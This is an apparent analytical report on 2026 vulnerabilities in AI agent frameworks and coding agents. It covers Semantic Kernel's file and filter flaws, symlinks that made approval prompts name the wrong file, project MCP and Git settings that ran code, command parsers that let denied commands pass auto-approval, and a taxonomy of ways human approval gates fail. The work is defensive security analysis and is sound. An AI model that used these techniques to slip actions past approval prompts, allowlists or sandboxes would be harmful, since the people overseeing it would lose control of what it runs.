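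Developers could easily have missed how important the update was. The commit list in NewReleases' *vectordata dotnet 10.0.0* calls the fix "refinement of filtering". The advisory, copied in GCVE's *GHSA-XJW9-4GW8-4RQX* (2026), describes the change as blocking dangerous attribute names. That sounds like a longer list of forbidden items, and it omits the more important change. The maintainers had altered the filter before, in version 1.39.2, according to NewReleases, and they refined it again on 12 March. They gave no public reason for either change, so it is unclear whether either was a security fix.

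### Whether both editions had the flaws

The published records support the following comparison.

| Flaw | .NET edition | Python edition |
|---|---|---|
| Download helper could save a file anywhere on the host | Affected before 1.71.0 | Sources disagree; new folder limits in 1.39.3 |
| Upload helper could read any file on the host | Affected before 1.71.0 | Affected before 1.39.3 |
| Search filter could run the model's input as code | No advisory | Affected before 1.39.4 |

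MITRE's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026), the official record of the filter flaw, names only the Python edition. The list of advisories for the .NET package includes GitLab's *Semantic Kernel has Arbitrary File Write via AI Agent Function Calling* but has no entry for the filter flaw. This suggests that the .NET edition did not have the flaw, but none of these records mentions a test of that edition.

The sources differ on whether the Python download helper had the problem. Microsoft's researchers describe the upload problem in both the Python and .NET editions but the download problem only in .NET, while Miggo lists both problems in both editions. Microsoft's researchers worked more closely with the code, but they do not say the Python download helper was safe.

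The maintainers fixed the file helpers in both editions at around the same time, but in separate releases. Python version 1.39.3 added a list of permitted folders, according to NewReleases. It was available by 10 February, when the next version came out, according to Wiz's *CVE-2026-26030*. The .NET release, 1.71.0, followed in mid-February.

Python developers were less likely than .NET developers to hear about the file flaw. Microsoft's advice on who is affected mentions only old .NET versions, even though the same article describes the upload problem in Python. The text of GitHub's advisory, copied in GCVE's *GHSA-2WW3-72RP-WPP4* (2026), also covers only .NET, but its machine-readable list includes the Python package. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-531* (2026) shows that the Python community's advisory database added the flaw on 29 June, nearly five months after GitHub. A Python developer who used the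 sandbox plugin but not the vector store could have concluded from Microsoft's advice that no update was necessary.

Some .NET developers may have installed the wrong version because the original CVE description, preserved in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-25592* (2026), gave 1.70.0 as the fixed version. The current description gives 1.71.0, and NVD's *CVE-2026-25592 Detail* (2026) dates the latest change to 18 February. The release notes for 1.71.0, in NewReleases' *github microsoft/semantic-kernel dotnet-1.71.0*, don't list the code change that the advisory cites, so it's unclear from them whether 1.70.0 contained part of the repair. Anyone who stopped at 1.70.0 should upgrade again.

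### Scores and labels

MITRE's *CVE-2026-25592* (2026) gives the file flaw the maximum score of 10, and the official record of the filter flaw has the same score. But both records list the privileges an attacker needs as low, which makes the score 9.9 under the CVSS formula. The formula would give 10 if the attacker needed no privileges.

Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) gives a severity score of 9.9, but one passage says that an attacker must be authenticated and another says that the attacker need not sign in. Either could be true, depending on the application. A hotel search on a public website may accept questions from anyone, while a company's internal search may require a login. Whoever scores a vulnerability in a library has to pick one answer for all the applications built with it.

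The weakness labels are misleading. Microsoft files the search filter flaw under CWE-749 (exposed dangerous function), which would suit the download helper flaw better. The official record lists the download helper flaw under CWE-22 (failure to keep file paths within a permitted folder), which covers the missing path check but not the decision to let the model call the function. Someone using CWE-749 to look for functions that developers should not have exposed would find the search filter and miss the download helper.

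CISA listed no known exploitation of either flaw in February. Microsoft said in March that it knew of no attacks using the filter flaw and considered them unlikely.

### Whether an approval prompt would have helped

An approval prompt that showed the full destination could have let a person catch the file flaw. Someone expecting a sales chart might have noticed that the file was going to an odd folder, if they knew which folders mattered. A prompt that asked only whether to download the file would not have been enough, nor would a saved approval covering every use of the function.

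The filter flaw would have been much harder for a person to catch. Developers usually reserve approval prompts for risky actions, and looking up hotels does not seem like one. If a prompt had appeared, the user would have seen a hotel search with strange text in place of the city. They might have refused because it looked wrong, but would have had no reason to suspect that the text would run as code. Binding would not have helped either, because the framework would have run exactly the search the user approved.

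Semantic Kernel probably did not ask for approval by default, though neither Microsoft's disclosure nor the advisories state this directly. Microsoft's researchers started a program on the hotel agent's host with a single message to the agent, and they mention no approval step. Microsoft's *Announcing the GA Release of Filters for .NET and Python* (2024) describes filters, which are code that lets developers control how and when functions run. Developers could use a filter to require approval, but they would have to write it themselves.

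For developers who couldn't upgrade immediately, the maintainers recommended such a filter as a temporary defence against the file flaw. It would check each file path against a list of permitted ones, without asking a person. This was good advice, because the developer knows where the application should save its files, and a user shown an unfamiliar path would have to guess.

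## Coding agents in July and October 2026: shared flaws and different responses

In July 2026, Wiz described coding agents, which edit and run the code in a software project, that asked permission to change a file in the project and then changed a different file elsewhere on the computer. The user therefore saw no unfamiliar path to question. In October, five advisories in four days described coding tools that ran commands or started programs without asking. The vendors of the agents Wiz described disagreed about whether there was anything to fix. One of the five products in the October advisories had already shut down, so its developers were not going to fix it.

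### One file name, another file

A symbolic link is an entry in a folder that looks like a file but points to another file. Writing to the link changes the file it points to. Suppose a technical writer keeps one spelling dictionary for all their work and puts a link to it in each project folder. They ask an agent to add a product name to one project's dictionary. The approval prompt shows a file in that project and the writer approves, but the edit changes the dictionary that every project uses.

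Someone who created a link can probably work out what happened when an agent followed it, but a link in a stranger's project could point to a file the project should not change, such as the user's login settings. Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published on 8 July, describes six coding agents that followed such links out of the project folder. When an agent asked for approval, the prompt named the link, not the file that would change. Binding the approval to the displayed name would not have helped, because that name was misleading.

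In several of the agents, the model identified the real file in its written reasoning. Claude Code's model noted a link to a settings file, but the prompt shown to the user named only the file in the project. The program presumably built the prompt from the name in the tool call, so nothing in the reasoning reached the user. The program should look up the real location itself in any case, because a model won't notice every link. Wiz prints the same sentence of reasoning under both Claude Code and Augment, so one attribution may be a mistake.

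| Product | Open source? | Did a prompt appear before the write? | Vendor's response | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | In part | No, only an undo button afterwards | Fixed on 27 May | CVE-2026-12958 |
| Claude Code | No | Yes, naming the link | Rejected the report | None |
| Augment | No | No, and no undo button | Called the behaviour expected | None |
| Cursor | No | Yes, naming the link | Fixed in version 3.0 | CVE-2026-50549 |
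| Google Antigravity | No | Yes, naming the link | Fixed on 22 May | Undecided in July |
| Windsurf | No | No, the accept and reject buttons appeared afterwards | Acknowledged the report in June, with no further answer by 8 July | None |

Three of the six products wrote the file before the user could approve or reject the change. An undo button can restore the old contents, but it can't reverse what another program did with the new contents in the meantime. These products need to show the real location in the prompt and also wait for an answer before writing. Augment also read files through links without asking and displayed their contents in the chat.

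None of the six is fully open source. AWS publishes the code of the Amazon Q language server, the component it repaired, so outsiders can look for the change there. For the other five, they have to trust the vendor or retest the product.

Only AWS and Cursor had CVE numbers for the flaw when Wiz published. Anyone searching a vulnerability database at that point would have missed Google, which had also fixed its product, and the three vendors that had not announced a fix.

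Wiz sells a product that detects these links, and Google, one of the six vendors, agreed in 2025 to buy Wiz. Neither fact casts much doubt on the behaviour. AWS and Cursor confirmed it by assigning CVE numbers, and Anthropic disputed who was responsible for the outcome. The vendors disagreed mostly about what a user accepts by opening a project.

### What trusting a folder covers

When a user first opens a folder, many coding tools ask whether the user trusts it, a check called workspace trust. Until the user agrees, the tool is supposed to block anything in the project that could run code. Afterwards, it treats the project's contents more or less as the user's own.

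Anthropic told Wiz, "This falls outside our current threat model," explaining that users "must confirm that they trust the directory prior to starting the session". The user had then also approved the edit. Augment eventually took a similar view. According to clinesec's *GhostApproval and the Coding-Agent Supply Chain*, it told SC Media that it had reproduced the findings but regarded the behaviour as expected. AWS treated the behaviour as a flaw, thanked Wiz for the report and said, "We have remediated this issue in language server version 1.69.0." Google and Cursor also fixed their products, though Wiz quotes no explanation from either.

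Anthropic's position holds the user responsible, but there is a practical argument for it. Projects usually contain scripts that install components or run tests, and a developer who trusts a project will run them. Anyone who could plant a link in the project could also have put harmful code in those scripts. A warning about links covers only one of the many things a hostile project can do, and a vendor could not keep a promise to catch them all.

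But the user was asked both to trust the folder and to approve the edit, and this argument makes the second question a formality. Trust in a folder does not obviously extend to files outside it, and the link led outside. If trusting the folder were enough, the agent would have no reason to ask before each edit. When it does ask, it should name the file it is going to change. Wiz has the stronger argument, and OpenClaw's maintainers reached a similar conclusion. They also trust the operator, yet they issued an advisory when their approval screen left out part of a command.

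It is unclear how Claude Code behaved when Wiz reported its finding. Anthropic told Wiz on 7 July that it had released a warning about links in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before Wiz wrote to it, as "proactive security hardening". But Wiz lists a later version, 2.1.42, for its finding. The warning may have covered only some files at first, or one of the accounts may be wrong. Wiz agrees that versions from 2.1.173 onwards identify the real file and warn the user before writing to a sensitive one. If the warning already existed in February, it's odd that Anthropic replied by citing its threat model rather than the warning.

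Anthropic's argument about workspace trust does not apply to a later Claude Code flaw, CVE-2026-88968, because a user who trusts a folder has not agreed to let sandboxed code reach outside the sandbox. *Claude Code below 2.1.251 let code in its Bash sandbox redirect an* (rulestack, 2026) describes how code inside the sandbox on a Mac could redirect a file edit to a place outside the project. The sandbox contained shell commands, but the file-editing tools ran outside it, much like Semantic Kernel's download helper. Version 2.1.251 fixed the flaw.

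### Before the user agrees

Vendors agree more readily about what a project may do before the user has decided whether to trust it. OSV's *CVE-2026-64811* (2026) records that JetBrains assigned a CVE number to a flaw that let a project run code in its IntelliJ IDEA editor "before granting project trust". Anthropic likewise fixed the two Claude Code flaws that took effect before the user accepted the trust dialog.

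Cursor's response to such a flaw was more ambiguous. *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Cursor fixed the misleading prompt within three days, then closed the report as "informative", the label Anthropic had given Wiz's report. A vendor can evidently change its code without accepting that it had a vulnerability. Cursor also does not promise that its allowlist of permitted commands will hold against a manipulated model. According to the security company HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2025), Cursor had told HiddenLayer that the allowlist was "best-effort, not a security boundary" and recommended its sandbox instead.

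Workspace trust is also difficult to enforce. The vulnerability tracker stack.watch lists fourteen JetBrains flaws from 6 November that affected untrusted projects or Safe Mode, the restricted state for projects the user has not trusted. They involved features as different as file watchers, build settings and database connections. JetBrains publishes these failures as vulnerabilities, which makes its total look worse than that of a vendor that quietly closes such reports. Still, the fourteen flaws suggest that many features read a project's files and have to respect the user's decision about whether to trust it.

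A user's approval means little if the trust dialog is vague about what they are approving. According to the security company Adversa AI, Claude Code's trust dialog used to warn users about MCP servers that came with a project, which are programs that give an agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol. It also let users continue with the servers turned off. Version 2.1 replaced it with a generic "Quick safety check" that does not mention the servers. A vendor that relies on the user's trust to justify what happens later should at least tell the user which programs the project wants to start.

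### Five advisories in October

*Coding-Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares five advisories published between 13 and 16 October. They cover Mistral Vibe, a coding agent from the French AI company Mistral; Roo Code, an add-on for code editors; Junie CLI, JetBrains's agent for the terminal; ZCode, from the Chinese AI company Z.ai; and the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's library for building agents on top of Claude Code.

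| Product | What it checked | What happened without a prompt | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Vibe | Its parser's reading of the command | The shell ran an additional command | 2.25.4 |
| Roo Code | An altered copy of the command | The shell ran a command the user had denied | No fix |
| Junie CLI | Not disclosed | An untrusted project's MCP settings could run code | 26.8.3 |
| ZCode | Nothing | It connected to every MCP server the project listed | No confirmed fix |
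| Claude Agent SDK for Python | Nothing | A session ID could make Claude Code start an MCP server | 0.2.121 |

Cornelißen writes that an update is enough for four of the five, but the status of the fix for ZCode, one of those four, is listed as unclear in the same article. Only three have a known fixed version.

The approval checks in Mistral Vibe and Roo Code parsed commands incorrectly. In Junie CLI and ZCode, the project's settings could start a program before the agent had proposed any command, so the command check did not apply. The SDK flaw had a similar effect, but the dangerous setting came from the session ID.

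### Checks that misread a command

Mistral Vibe parses a command into parts and classifies them before deciding whether to ask the user. The parser treated one part of the command as ordinary text, but the shell ran it as a second command. Vibe approved the harmless command it had recognised, and both ran. Mistral released the fix a month before the advisory appeared.

Roo Code can automatically run commands that match the user's allowlist and not their denylist. Before checking a command against those lists, it removed supposedly irrelevant text. It removed too much, so a denied command could look like an allowed one, and the shell then ran the original command. The flaw affected only users who had turned on automatic approval. For them, a file in the project could trigger it if the model followed instructions in that file.

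OpenClaw's allowlist failed in the same way in February. The two October products both misread commands, though they used different methods. Roo Code used a simple text pattern for the step that failed, while Mistral Vibe used a parser written for the shell's language. OpenClaw now stops to ask the user when a command contains an unknown option, and Roo Code and Mistral Vibe could do the same for any command they cannot fully parse.

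An agent can interpret a command correctly and still run it under a bad rule. HiddenLayer lists another Mistral Vibe flaw, CVE-2026-87988, dated 11 September. Mistral had let Vibe run 31 more commands without asking the user because they only read files. Vibe did not check which files they read, so the commands could read private files anywhere on the computer, including those in folders with passwords.

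Junie CLI also had a problem with saved approvals. On 6 November, stack.watch listed CVE-2026-123315, which allowed commands to run through the "Allow Similar Commands" option. The one-line description does not specify which commands Junie treated as similar. JetBrains fixed the flaw in version 26.8.24, so anyone who updated to 26.8.3 because of the October advisory needs to update again.

### Settings that arrive with the project

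An MCP server can be a remote service or a program on the user's computer. The settings for a local server contain the command that starts it. A project that supplies its own MCP settings can therefore supply a command, and an agent that connects to the server as soon as the user opens the project will run that command.

ZCode version 3.11.2.6792 connected to all the servers in a project's settings file when the user opened the folder, and it started the local ones directly. The researcher who found the flaw also showed that a connected server could obtain the user's ZCode credentials. Until Z.ai confirms a fix, it is safest not to open other people's projects in ZCode.

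JetBrains has disclosed less about Junie CLI. Its advisory establishes that an untrusted project's MCP settings could run code before version 26.8.3, but not whether a trust check was missing or gave the wrong result. *From Project Guidance to Command Execution*, by the security company Mindgard, describes an earlier Junie flaw, CVE-2026-41153, in which a file of guidance for the agent could lead to unsafe commands. JetBrains fixed that flaw in December 2025. Mindgard argued for a firm separation between configuration the user trusts and content that comes with a project. The MCP flaw suggests that JetBrains had not yet applied this separation to every kind of project file.

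Claude Code offers a partial model for handling MCP servers. According to Cornelißen's summary of its documentation, it asks a separate question before an interactive session uses servers from the project. In automated runs and SDK sessions, nobody is there to answer, so Claude Code loads the servers without asking. It therefore fails open in the setting where a company is most likely to process code from strangers, such as automatic checks on outside contributions. Blocking the project's servers unless the operator had approved them in advance would be safer, though it would break some existing automation. Operators can already block individual servers by name, but only if they know which servers to expect.

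Like MCP settings, settings in Git, the software most projects use to track changes, can start programs. Some make Git run a program during routine operations, and these can travel with a copied project. NVD's *CVE-2026-67623 Detail* says that Mistral Vibe before version 2.23.3 ran a routine Git command without turning such a setting off. In September, The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reported eight flaws involving Git settings across seven coding agents, four of them unpatched at the time. A user who saw the agent check for changed files would have had no reason to think that the project had run a program. An approval prompt for the Git command would not have helped much, since the command looks harmless.

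An attacker could exploit the Claude Agent SDK flaw without a hostile project. Applications can use the SDK to resume an earlier conversation by giving its session ID. The SDK passed this ID on without checking it, and Claude Code could interpret certain values as settings. One of those settings could start a local MCP server, running a program outside the permissions the developer had set in the SDK. The flaw affected only applications that accepted a session ID from someone else, for instance through a web form, rather than creating and storing their own.

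This was the only one of the five rated critical, although it applied only under narrow conditions. Developers can judge the danger better from where their application's session IDs come from than from the rating. Updating to 0.2.121 is sensible either way, because a later version of the application could accept IDs from users.

### Roo Code after its last release

Roo Code's developers released version 3.54.0 on 15 May 2026 and archived the project the next day. People can still install and use the add-on, but an update check will find nothing newer, which a user could easily take to mean that their copy is safe. CraftedSignal's *Roo Code* lists every version through 3.54.0 as affected by the October flaw, CVE-2026-110202. In practice, that covers every copy in use, and no official fix will come.

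Since the closure, it was also the fourth flaw in the code that decides whether a command may run automatically. VulnCheck's *Roo Code Command Injection via Parameter Expansion Parsing* covers the first, from July. NVD's *CVE-2026-63108 Detail* marks it "Unsupported When Assigned", meaning that the product had already lost support when the flaw received its number. Two more followed in September, covered in VulnCheck's *Roo-Code 3.54.0 Auto-Approve Bypass via Shell Parser Word-Boundary Mismatch* and *Roo Code Auto Approve Bypass via Shell Command Pipe Operator*. In all four, the check parses a command incorrectly and approves it, and the shell runs something the user had not allowed.

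While Roo Code was active, its maintainers fixed flaws like these. OSV's *CVE-2025-65946* (2025) describes a mistake that let Roo Code run commands outside the user's allowlist. The maintainers fixed it in version 3.26.7, and NVD links to their patch for another command-injection flaw. Researchers have kept finding flaws at about the same rate or faster, but the repairs have stopped, so the project's closure changed the risk of using Roo Code more than any single advisory did.

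Users who can't switch immediately should turn off automatic approval for commands. All four flaws depend on it, and without it Roo Code asks about each command. Users then lose the convenience that many wanted from the feature, and they are still exposed to flaws elsewhere in the program that nobody will repair.

Because Roo Code is open source, other developers can keep working on copies of it. Kilo Code grew out of Roo Code, which began as a copy of Cline. Cornelißen reports that Kilo Code and Cline are still in development, but not whether either ever had the October flaw or has corrected it. The CVE records list only Roo Code as affected, which is weak evidence that the other two are unaffected, since the records don't show that anyone tested Kilo Code or Cline.

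Kilo Code is more likely than Cline to have inherited the faulty check because it started from Roo Code's code, though it may have rewritten that part since. Cline would share the fault only if the check dates from before Cline and Roo Code separated, or if Cline's developers later copied it back. Switching to either one makes future fixes possible again, but a user who plans to turn on automatic approval there should first ask the maintainers whether they have examined all four flaws. A company with its own programmers could instead patch Roo Code privately, but after four flaws in about three months, that would be ongoing work.

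## The same rule enforced on one path and missing on another

Kilo Code and Cline might have Roo Code's flaw because the three products share code. A flaw can also recur within one product when developers add a check to one code path but not another. Researchers have studied both kinds of repetition for years, mostly in older software such as the Linux kernel.

### How researchers find repeated flaws

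In 2017, Frank Li and Vern Paxson estimated how often security fixes are incomplete by looking for vulnerabilities that had more than one fix. They collected 4,080 fixes for 3,094 vulnerabilities, according to *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (2018), a later summary of their work. They excluded vulnerabilities whose fixes all arrived within a day, since developers often split one repair into several pieces. That left 440 vulnerabilities with follow-up fixes, or 14.2 percent of the total. They read a random 50 of these and judged the first fix incomplete in 26, or 52 percent. Applying that share to the 14.2 percent, they estimated that about 7 percent of security fixes did not fully remove the flaw.

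Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) still cite this figure in *SoK*, a study of how AI is changing vulnerability research. The figure is probably too low, because Li and Paxson could find a follow-up fix only if the NVD listed it or its description named the original vulnerability or fix.

In a newer study, *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, Qi, Li and Wang (2026) looked at 25,113 vulnerabilities with public fixes in open-source code and found 1,646 for which the NVD listed several fixes. They sorted these by hand and classed 641 as incomplete fixes, or 2.6 percent of all the vulnerabilities. Qi and colleagues relied on the NVD's lists, while Li and Paxson also searched each project's history, so the lower figure doesn't show that developers have improved. Both methods can miss a path that later gets its own CVE number, as PraisonAI's template path did.

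Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, searched 17 bug trackers and databases for the word "incomplete" and found 26 incomplete security fixes in the Linux kernel. In some, the developers had understood the flaw but overlooked similar code elsewhere. One fix, for example, corrected several file systems but missed another that needed the same change. Liu and colleagues then turned known fixes into patterns, searched the kernel for code that still lacked those fixes, and found two incomplete fixes that nobody had reported. They put the share of incomplete fixes at 12 percent, apparently by including the 5 percent of fixes that Li and Paxson estimated had introduced new errors.

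Flaws also spread when developers copy vulnerable code. Clone detectors look for these copies by matching a fingerprint of the original. Qi and colleagues tested two of these tools on flaws that needed fixes in several places. They gave each tool the first fix and checked whether it could find the other places. FIRE found 52 percent, compared with 90 percent in an earlier test on ordinary copies, and ReDebug found 17 percent.

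Variant analysis starts from a known flaw and looks for others with the same cause, even where the code looks different. Attackers do this too. According to Dark Reading's *Patch Imperfect* (2021), Google researcher Maddie Stone reported that over a third of the zero-days discovered in 2020 (flaws with no fix available at the time) were variants of flaws already disclosed or incompletely fixed.

A missing permission check is hard for a clone detector to find, because the path with the check and the path without it may share only the function they both call. OpenClaw's approval gate had a flaw of this kind.

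### Two ways to approve a command

OpenClaw's gateway lets an operator give each client program its own permissions. One permission lets a client send chat messages, another lets it approve or deny pending commands, and a third covers administration. For example, an operator might let a chat window on a shared family computer send messages but not approve commands.

That window could still have approved commands using the sibling path described earlier, a chat command that reached the approval function through a privileged internal client (GitHub, *OpenClaw authorization bypass*, 2026, GHSA-mqpw-46fh-299h).

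The function's check presumably ran and passed, because it looked at the internal client's permissions instead of those of the client that sent the message. Version 2026.2.2 made the chat command require the sending client to have the approvals or administration permission.

GitLab's *OpenClaw authorization bypass* (2026) scores the flaw 7.2 on the assumption that an attacker needs high privileges. That seems wrong, since the flaw let a client with few privileges approve commands. Assuming low privileges would raise the score to 8.8.

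The repair changed only the approval command, and other chat commands had similar gaps. On 26 March, GitHub's *OpenClaw's mutating internal ACP chat commands missed operator.admin scope enforcement* (2026) described commands that could change settings without the administration permission. These commands were part of OpenClaw's support for ACP, a protocol for connecting coding agents to other software. Four days later, GitLab published GHSA-vqvg-86cc-cg83, about the chat command that edits the lists of people allowed to message the agent. Four comparable groups of commands required the administration permission, but this one had lacked the check since version 2026.1.20. A direct request to change these lists did require the permission, according to GitLab's entry for another advisory from the same day.

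The approval command needed a second repair. The February repair had added a check on gateway clients, which did not cover approvals typed in Discord. Operators can name the Discord users who may approve commands, but OpenClaw ignored that list when it handled those approvals. OSV gives 2026.3.28 as the fixed version.

### Thirteen advisories about changeable names

OpenClaw connects to each messaging service through an adapter, which checks whether a sender is on the operator's allowlist before passing the message to the agent. Suwansathit and colleagues examined 35 advisories about these adapters, apparently the ones filed by February. In 13 of them, the adapter identified authorised people by a name that users could change. The affected services included Google Chat, Discord, Matrix and iMessage.

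Nextcloud Talk, a self-hosted chat service, gives each user a permanent ID and a display name that the user can edit. OpenClaw's adapter accepted a match on either one, so someone could pass as an allowed person by changing their display name to that person's ID.

Telegram gives each account a permanent number and lets the user choose a username. The adapter accepted both. Usernames can pass from one person to another, so an operator who had allowed a friend's username could end up allowing a stranger who took it over.

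In both adapters, the maintainers removed the changeable name from the comparison. GitHub's *Nextcloud Talk allowlist bypass via actor.name display name spoofing* (2026) lists the fix in version 2026.2.6 of the adapter, which users install separately. The Telegram fix, in OpenClaw 2026.2.14, took more work because some operators had already put usernames on their allowlists, and the update would have locked those users out. According to GitHub's *OpenClaw Telegram allowlist authorization accepted mutable usernames* (2026), the maintainers added a warning about such entries and a repair tool that tries to replace each username with the account's numeric ID.

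The two flaws have CVSS 4.0 scores of 9.3 and 6.9. The Telegram flaw was harder to exploit, since a username had to pass to a new owner first, but the two vectors rate the attacks as equally easy. They differ only in their ratings for damage, even though a stranger would gain access to the agent in both cases.

The developers had meant to accept names. Suwansathit and colleagues point out that the Nextcloud Talk code had a separate result for a match by name, and that the Telegram adapter had a test confirming that usernames worked. When the maintainers fixed the flaw, they kept that test but reversed its expected result.

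OpenClaw later made permanent IDs the default for lists of allowed senders. *fix(security): make allowFrom id-only by default with dangerous name opt-in* keeps name matching as a setting with "dangerously" in its name, for operators who still depend on it. The change did not cover channels or rooms. *fix(routing): require ids for slack and msteams allowlists* extended the default to Slack channels and Microsoft Teams. Nextcloud Talk needed another fix because it matched rooms by name, according to an April advisory that GitLab lists as a duplicate. Sender access also needed another fix, in version 2026.5.3, for a Slack flaw that GitHub says could give one person the agent access meant for another.

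### Oversights, choices and repeated mistakes

A check may be missing because the developers enforced the rule on one path and overlooked a sibling path. They may also have left it out deliberately. Or different developers may have made the same mistake independently, with no earlier check to copy.

Garware also distinguishes a separate path from a different input on the same path. This comparison excludes OpenClaw's shortened option names because they were a different input to a check that already ran.

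| Paths | Rule | Where it held | Where it was missing | Did one fix cover every path? | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw approvals | Only authorised clients and people may approve commands | Direct requests | Chat command, including on Discord | No, it took two | Overlooked sibling |
| OpenClaw settings | Changes need the administration permission | Direct requests and some chat commands | ACP and allowlist commands | No, they had separate advisories | Overlooked sibling |
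| OpenClaw messaging adapters | Identify people by permanent IDs | None of the adapters in the 13 advisories | Nextcloud Talk, Telegram and others | No, each adapter needed a change | Repeated mistake |
| PraisonAI recipes | Dangerous tools need permission | Ordinary runs | Streaming | Yes, for these two paths | Overlooked sibling |
| PraisonAI tool loaders | Load local code only if the operator allows it | Paths already fixed | Templates, then agent creation | No, it took four | Overlooked sibling |
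| Semantic Kernel editions | Keep file transfers within permitted folders | Neither edition before the fixes | Uploads in both, downloads at least in .NET | No, each edition had its own release | Repeated mistake |
| CrewAI backends | Run code in a container | When Docker was available | When it was not | Yes, the maintainers removed the tool | Deliberate |
| Hermes backends | Ask before dangerous commands | Local and SSH | Containers and cloud sandboxes | No fix, because the maintainers intend it | Deliberate |
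| Six coding agents | Don't edit outside the project without informed consent | None of the six | All six | No, each vendor has to fix its own | Repeated mistake |

Each explanation calls for a different response. Developers can find an overlooked path in their own code by searching for everything that calls the sensitive function. That search would not have helped the vendors of the six coding agents, because their code is separate and each vendor would have had to learn of the problem from someone else.

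The flaws in the messaging adapters are harder to classify. They began as a repeated mistake, because each adapter's developer decided separately which name to trust. But once the maintainers had corrected some adapters, they knew the rule, and any adapter they left unchanged was an overlooked sibling. The later Slack flaw seems to belong in that group.

A deliberate difference between paths can also be reasonable. OpenClaw keeps some web endpoints for compatibility with other software, and anyone holding the shared secret counts as a full operator there. The maintainers document this, and the March advisory on the allowlist command explicitly excludes those endpoints. An auditor who reported them as a missed path would be asking for a new rule.

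Even so, a difference that developers chose and documented can be a vulnerability, so users still have to judge whether it is safe. Garware describes Langroid, an agent framework whose trusted mode places fewer limits on the code it evaluates. The fixes for two earlier advisories had tightened only the default mode, so Garware does not count the looser trusted mode as an incomplete fix. A later advisory, CVE-2026-54769, treated it as a vulnerability. OpenClaw's adapter for Twilio, a telephone and messaging service, also had an option to skip the check that a message came from Twilio. The documentation called the option "less secure", and the maintainers eventually removed it.

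### Whether scattered checks are to blame

Suwansathit and colleagues blame the way OpenClaw's developers organised its checks. Each part of the program has its own trust checks, often written separately at each call site (a place in the code that calls a function), and no common boundary applies the rule to every request. A developer who adds a new command or adapter has to remember to include the check, and eventually someone forgets.

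OpenClaw's chat commands and PraisonAI's tool loaders fit this account well. But OpenClaw already had a shared function for checking a client's permissions. The allowlist command did not call it, though several groups of chat commands did. As with PraisonAI's guarded tool loading, the shared check did not protect paths that never called it.

The approval flaw needs a further explanation because its check was in the right place but examined the wrong client. Suwansathit and colleagues propose that every request carry a record of where it came from, and that OpenClaw check this record whenever the request passes from one part of the program to another. This would probably have prevented the flaw, since the gateway could still have identified the approval as coming from a client allowed only to send messages.

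A single shared function for identifying senders would not necessarily have prevented all 13 adapter flaws, as the paper claims it would. The developers of the Nextcloud Talk and Telegram adapters accepted names on purpose. If they had written the shared function the same way, every adapter would have accepted names. The maintainers could then have corrected them all with one change, which is an advantage, but every service would have had the flaw until they did.

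Scattered checks don't explain the rest of the table either. The differences between backends in CrewAI and Hermes were deliberate. The six coding agents come from different companies, so they had no central place for a shared check.

The advisories also don't show how much safer central checks are, because they mostly record checks that failed. Suwansathit and colleagues studied only one framework. A fair test would compare frameworks that had received similar scrutiny but organised their checks differently.

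### When a shared check fails

Many of OpenClaw's chat commands checked permissions only for requests from its own clients, not for messages from outside services such as Telegram. Shared code classified each request as one or the other. An advisory GitLab published on 2 July, GHSA-hw9r-h9mr-4jff, describes an error in this classification. If a client sent a message into a conversation linked to an outside service, OpenClaw could treat it as an outside message and skip the permission checks.

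According to Miggo, one wrong decision let a client with permission only to send messages approve pending commands and change plugins, general settings, MCP servers, allowlists and ACP settings. The maintainers had spent February and March adding missing checks to some of the commands that perform these actions.

A single guard had also failed in April. OpenClaw stopped the model from changing any setting on a protected list. According to OSV's entry for GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr, the maintainers updated this list by hand, and it fell behind as they added new settings. The model could then change unlisted settings that affected command execution, network traffic and credential forwarding. Version 2026.4.23 replaced the list with a list of settings the model may change, and OpenClaw now blocks all others.

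These cases are a serious argument against relying on one check, because with separate checks, a mistake in the approval command leaves the plugin command protected. But a flaw in a shared check is easier to repair. Version 2026.5.18 fixed the July flaw for every affected command, whereas the earlier gaps in individual commands took at least three releases to close.

Central checks therefore seem the better choice if they fail closed. If OpenClaw can't tell where a request came from, it should apply the stricter rule, even though this will sometimes block a legitimate command. Developers could also keep a second check on the most dangerous operations, such as approving a command, but it has to use different information from the first. In July, each OpenClaw command had its own permission check, but all of these checks relied on the same wrong information about where the request came from.

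## What kinds of failure the advisories show

Some approvals fail because a check is missing. In many other cases, the check ran and a person answered the prompt, but the machine did something that person had not agreed to. Sorting the cases by how the approval failed makes it easier to compare products that share no code, and gives some idea of which failures rarely reach the public record.

### Eight classes of failure

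An approval can fail at each step of the process. The framework has to detect that an action needs approval, describe the action accurately, and wait a reasonable time for an answer from someone authorized to give it. It then has to run exactly what that person approved, without applying the approval to any other action.

| Class | Definition | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading prompt | The prompt leaves out or misstates part of the action | OpenClaw's trimmed spaces, shortened commands and omitted environment variables; links in Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity |
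| Changed action | The action changes between approval and execution | OpenClaw's script files and rebuilt arguments |
| Overbroad reuse | Permission for one action also covers others that the person did not mean to allow | OpenClaw's wrappers and skill programs; PraisonAI's stored approvals |
| Misread command | The check interprets a request differently from the program that carries it out | OpenClaw's shortened options; Mistral Vibe's parser; Roo Code; PraisonAI's two recipe files |
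| Wrong approver | Someone without the authority to approve an action does so, or changes the approval rules | OpenClaw's chat command and Discord approvals; PraisonAI's unprotected allowlist |
| Missing gate | No check runs, or the framework goes ahead when it cannot complete one | PraisonAI's streaming and tool loading; CrewAI's fallback; Semantic Kernel's download helper; Augment; ZCode |
| Late prompt | The action takes effect before the person answers | Windsurf; IntelliJ IDEA; two Claude Code flaws |
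| Stalled approval | The framework waits indefinitely for an answer | AG-UI |

Comparing what the person saw with the request the framework held when they answered distinguishes a misleading prompt from a changed action. The prompt was misleading if the two already differed, and the action changed afterwards if they matched but something else ran. This test doesn't settle which kind of failure OpenClaw's flaw involving different gateway and node environments is, because the CVE record doesn't show when the difference arose.

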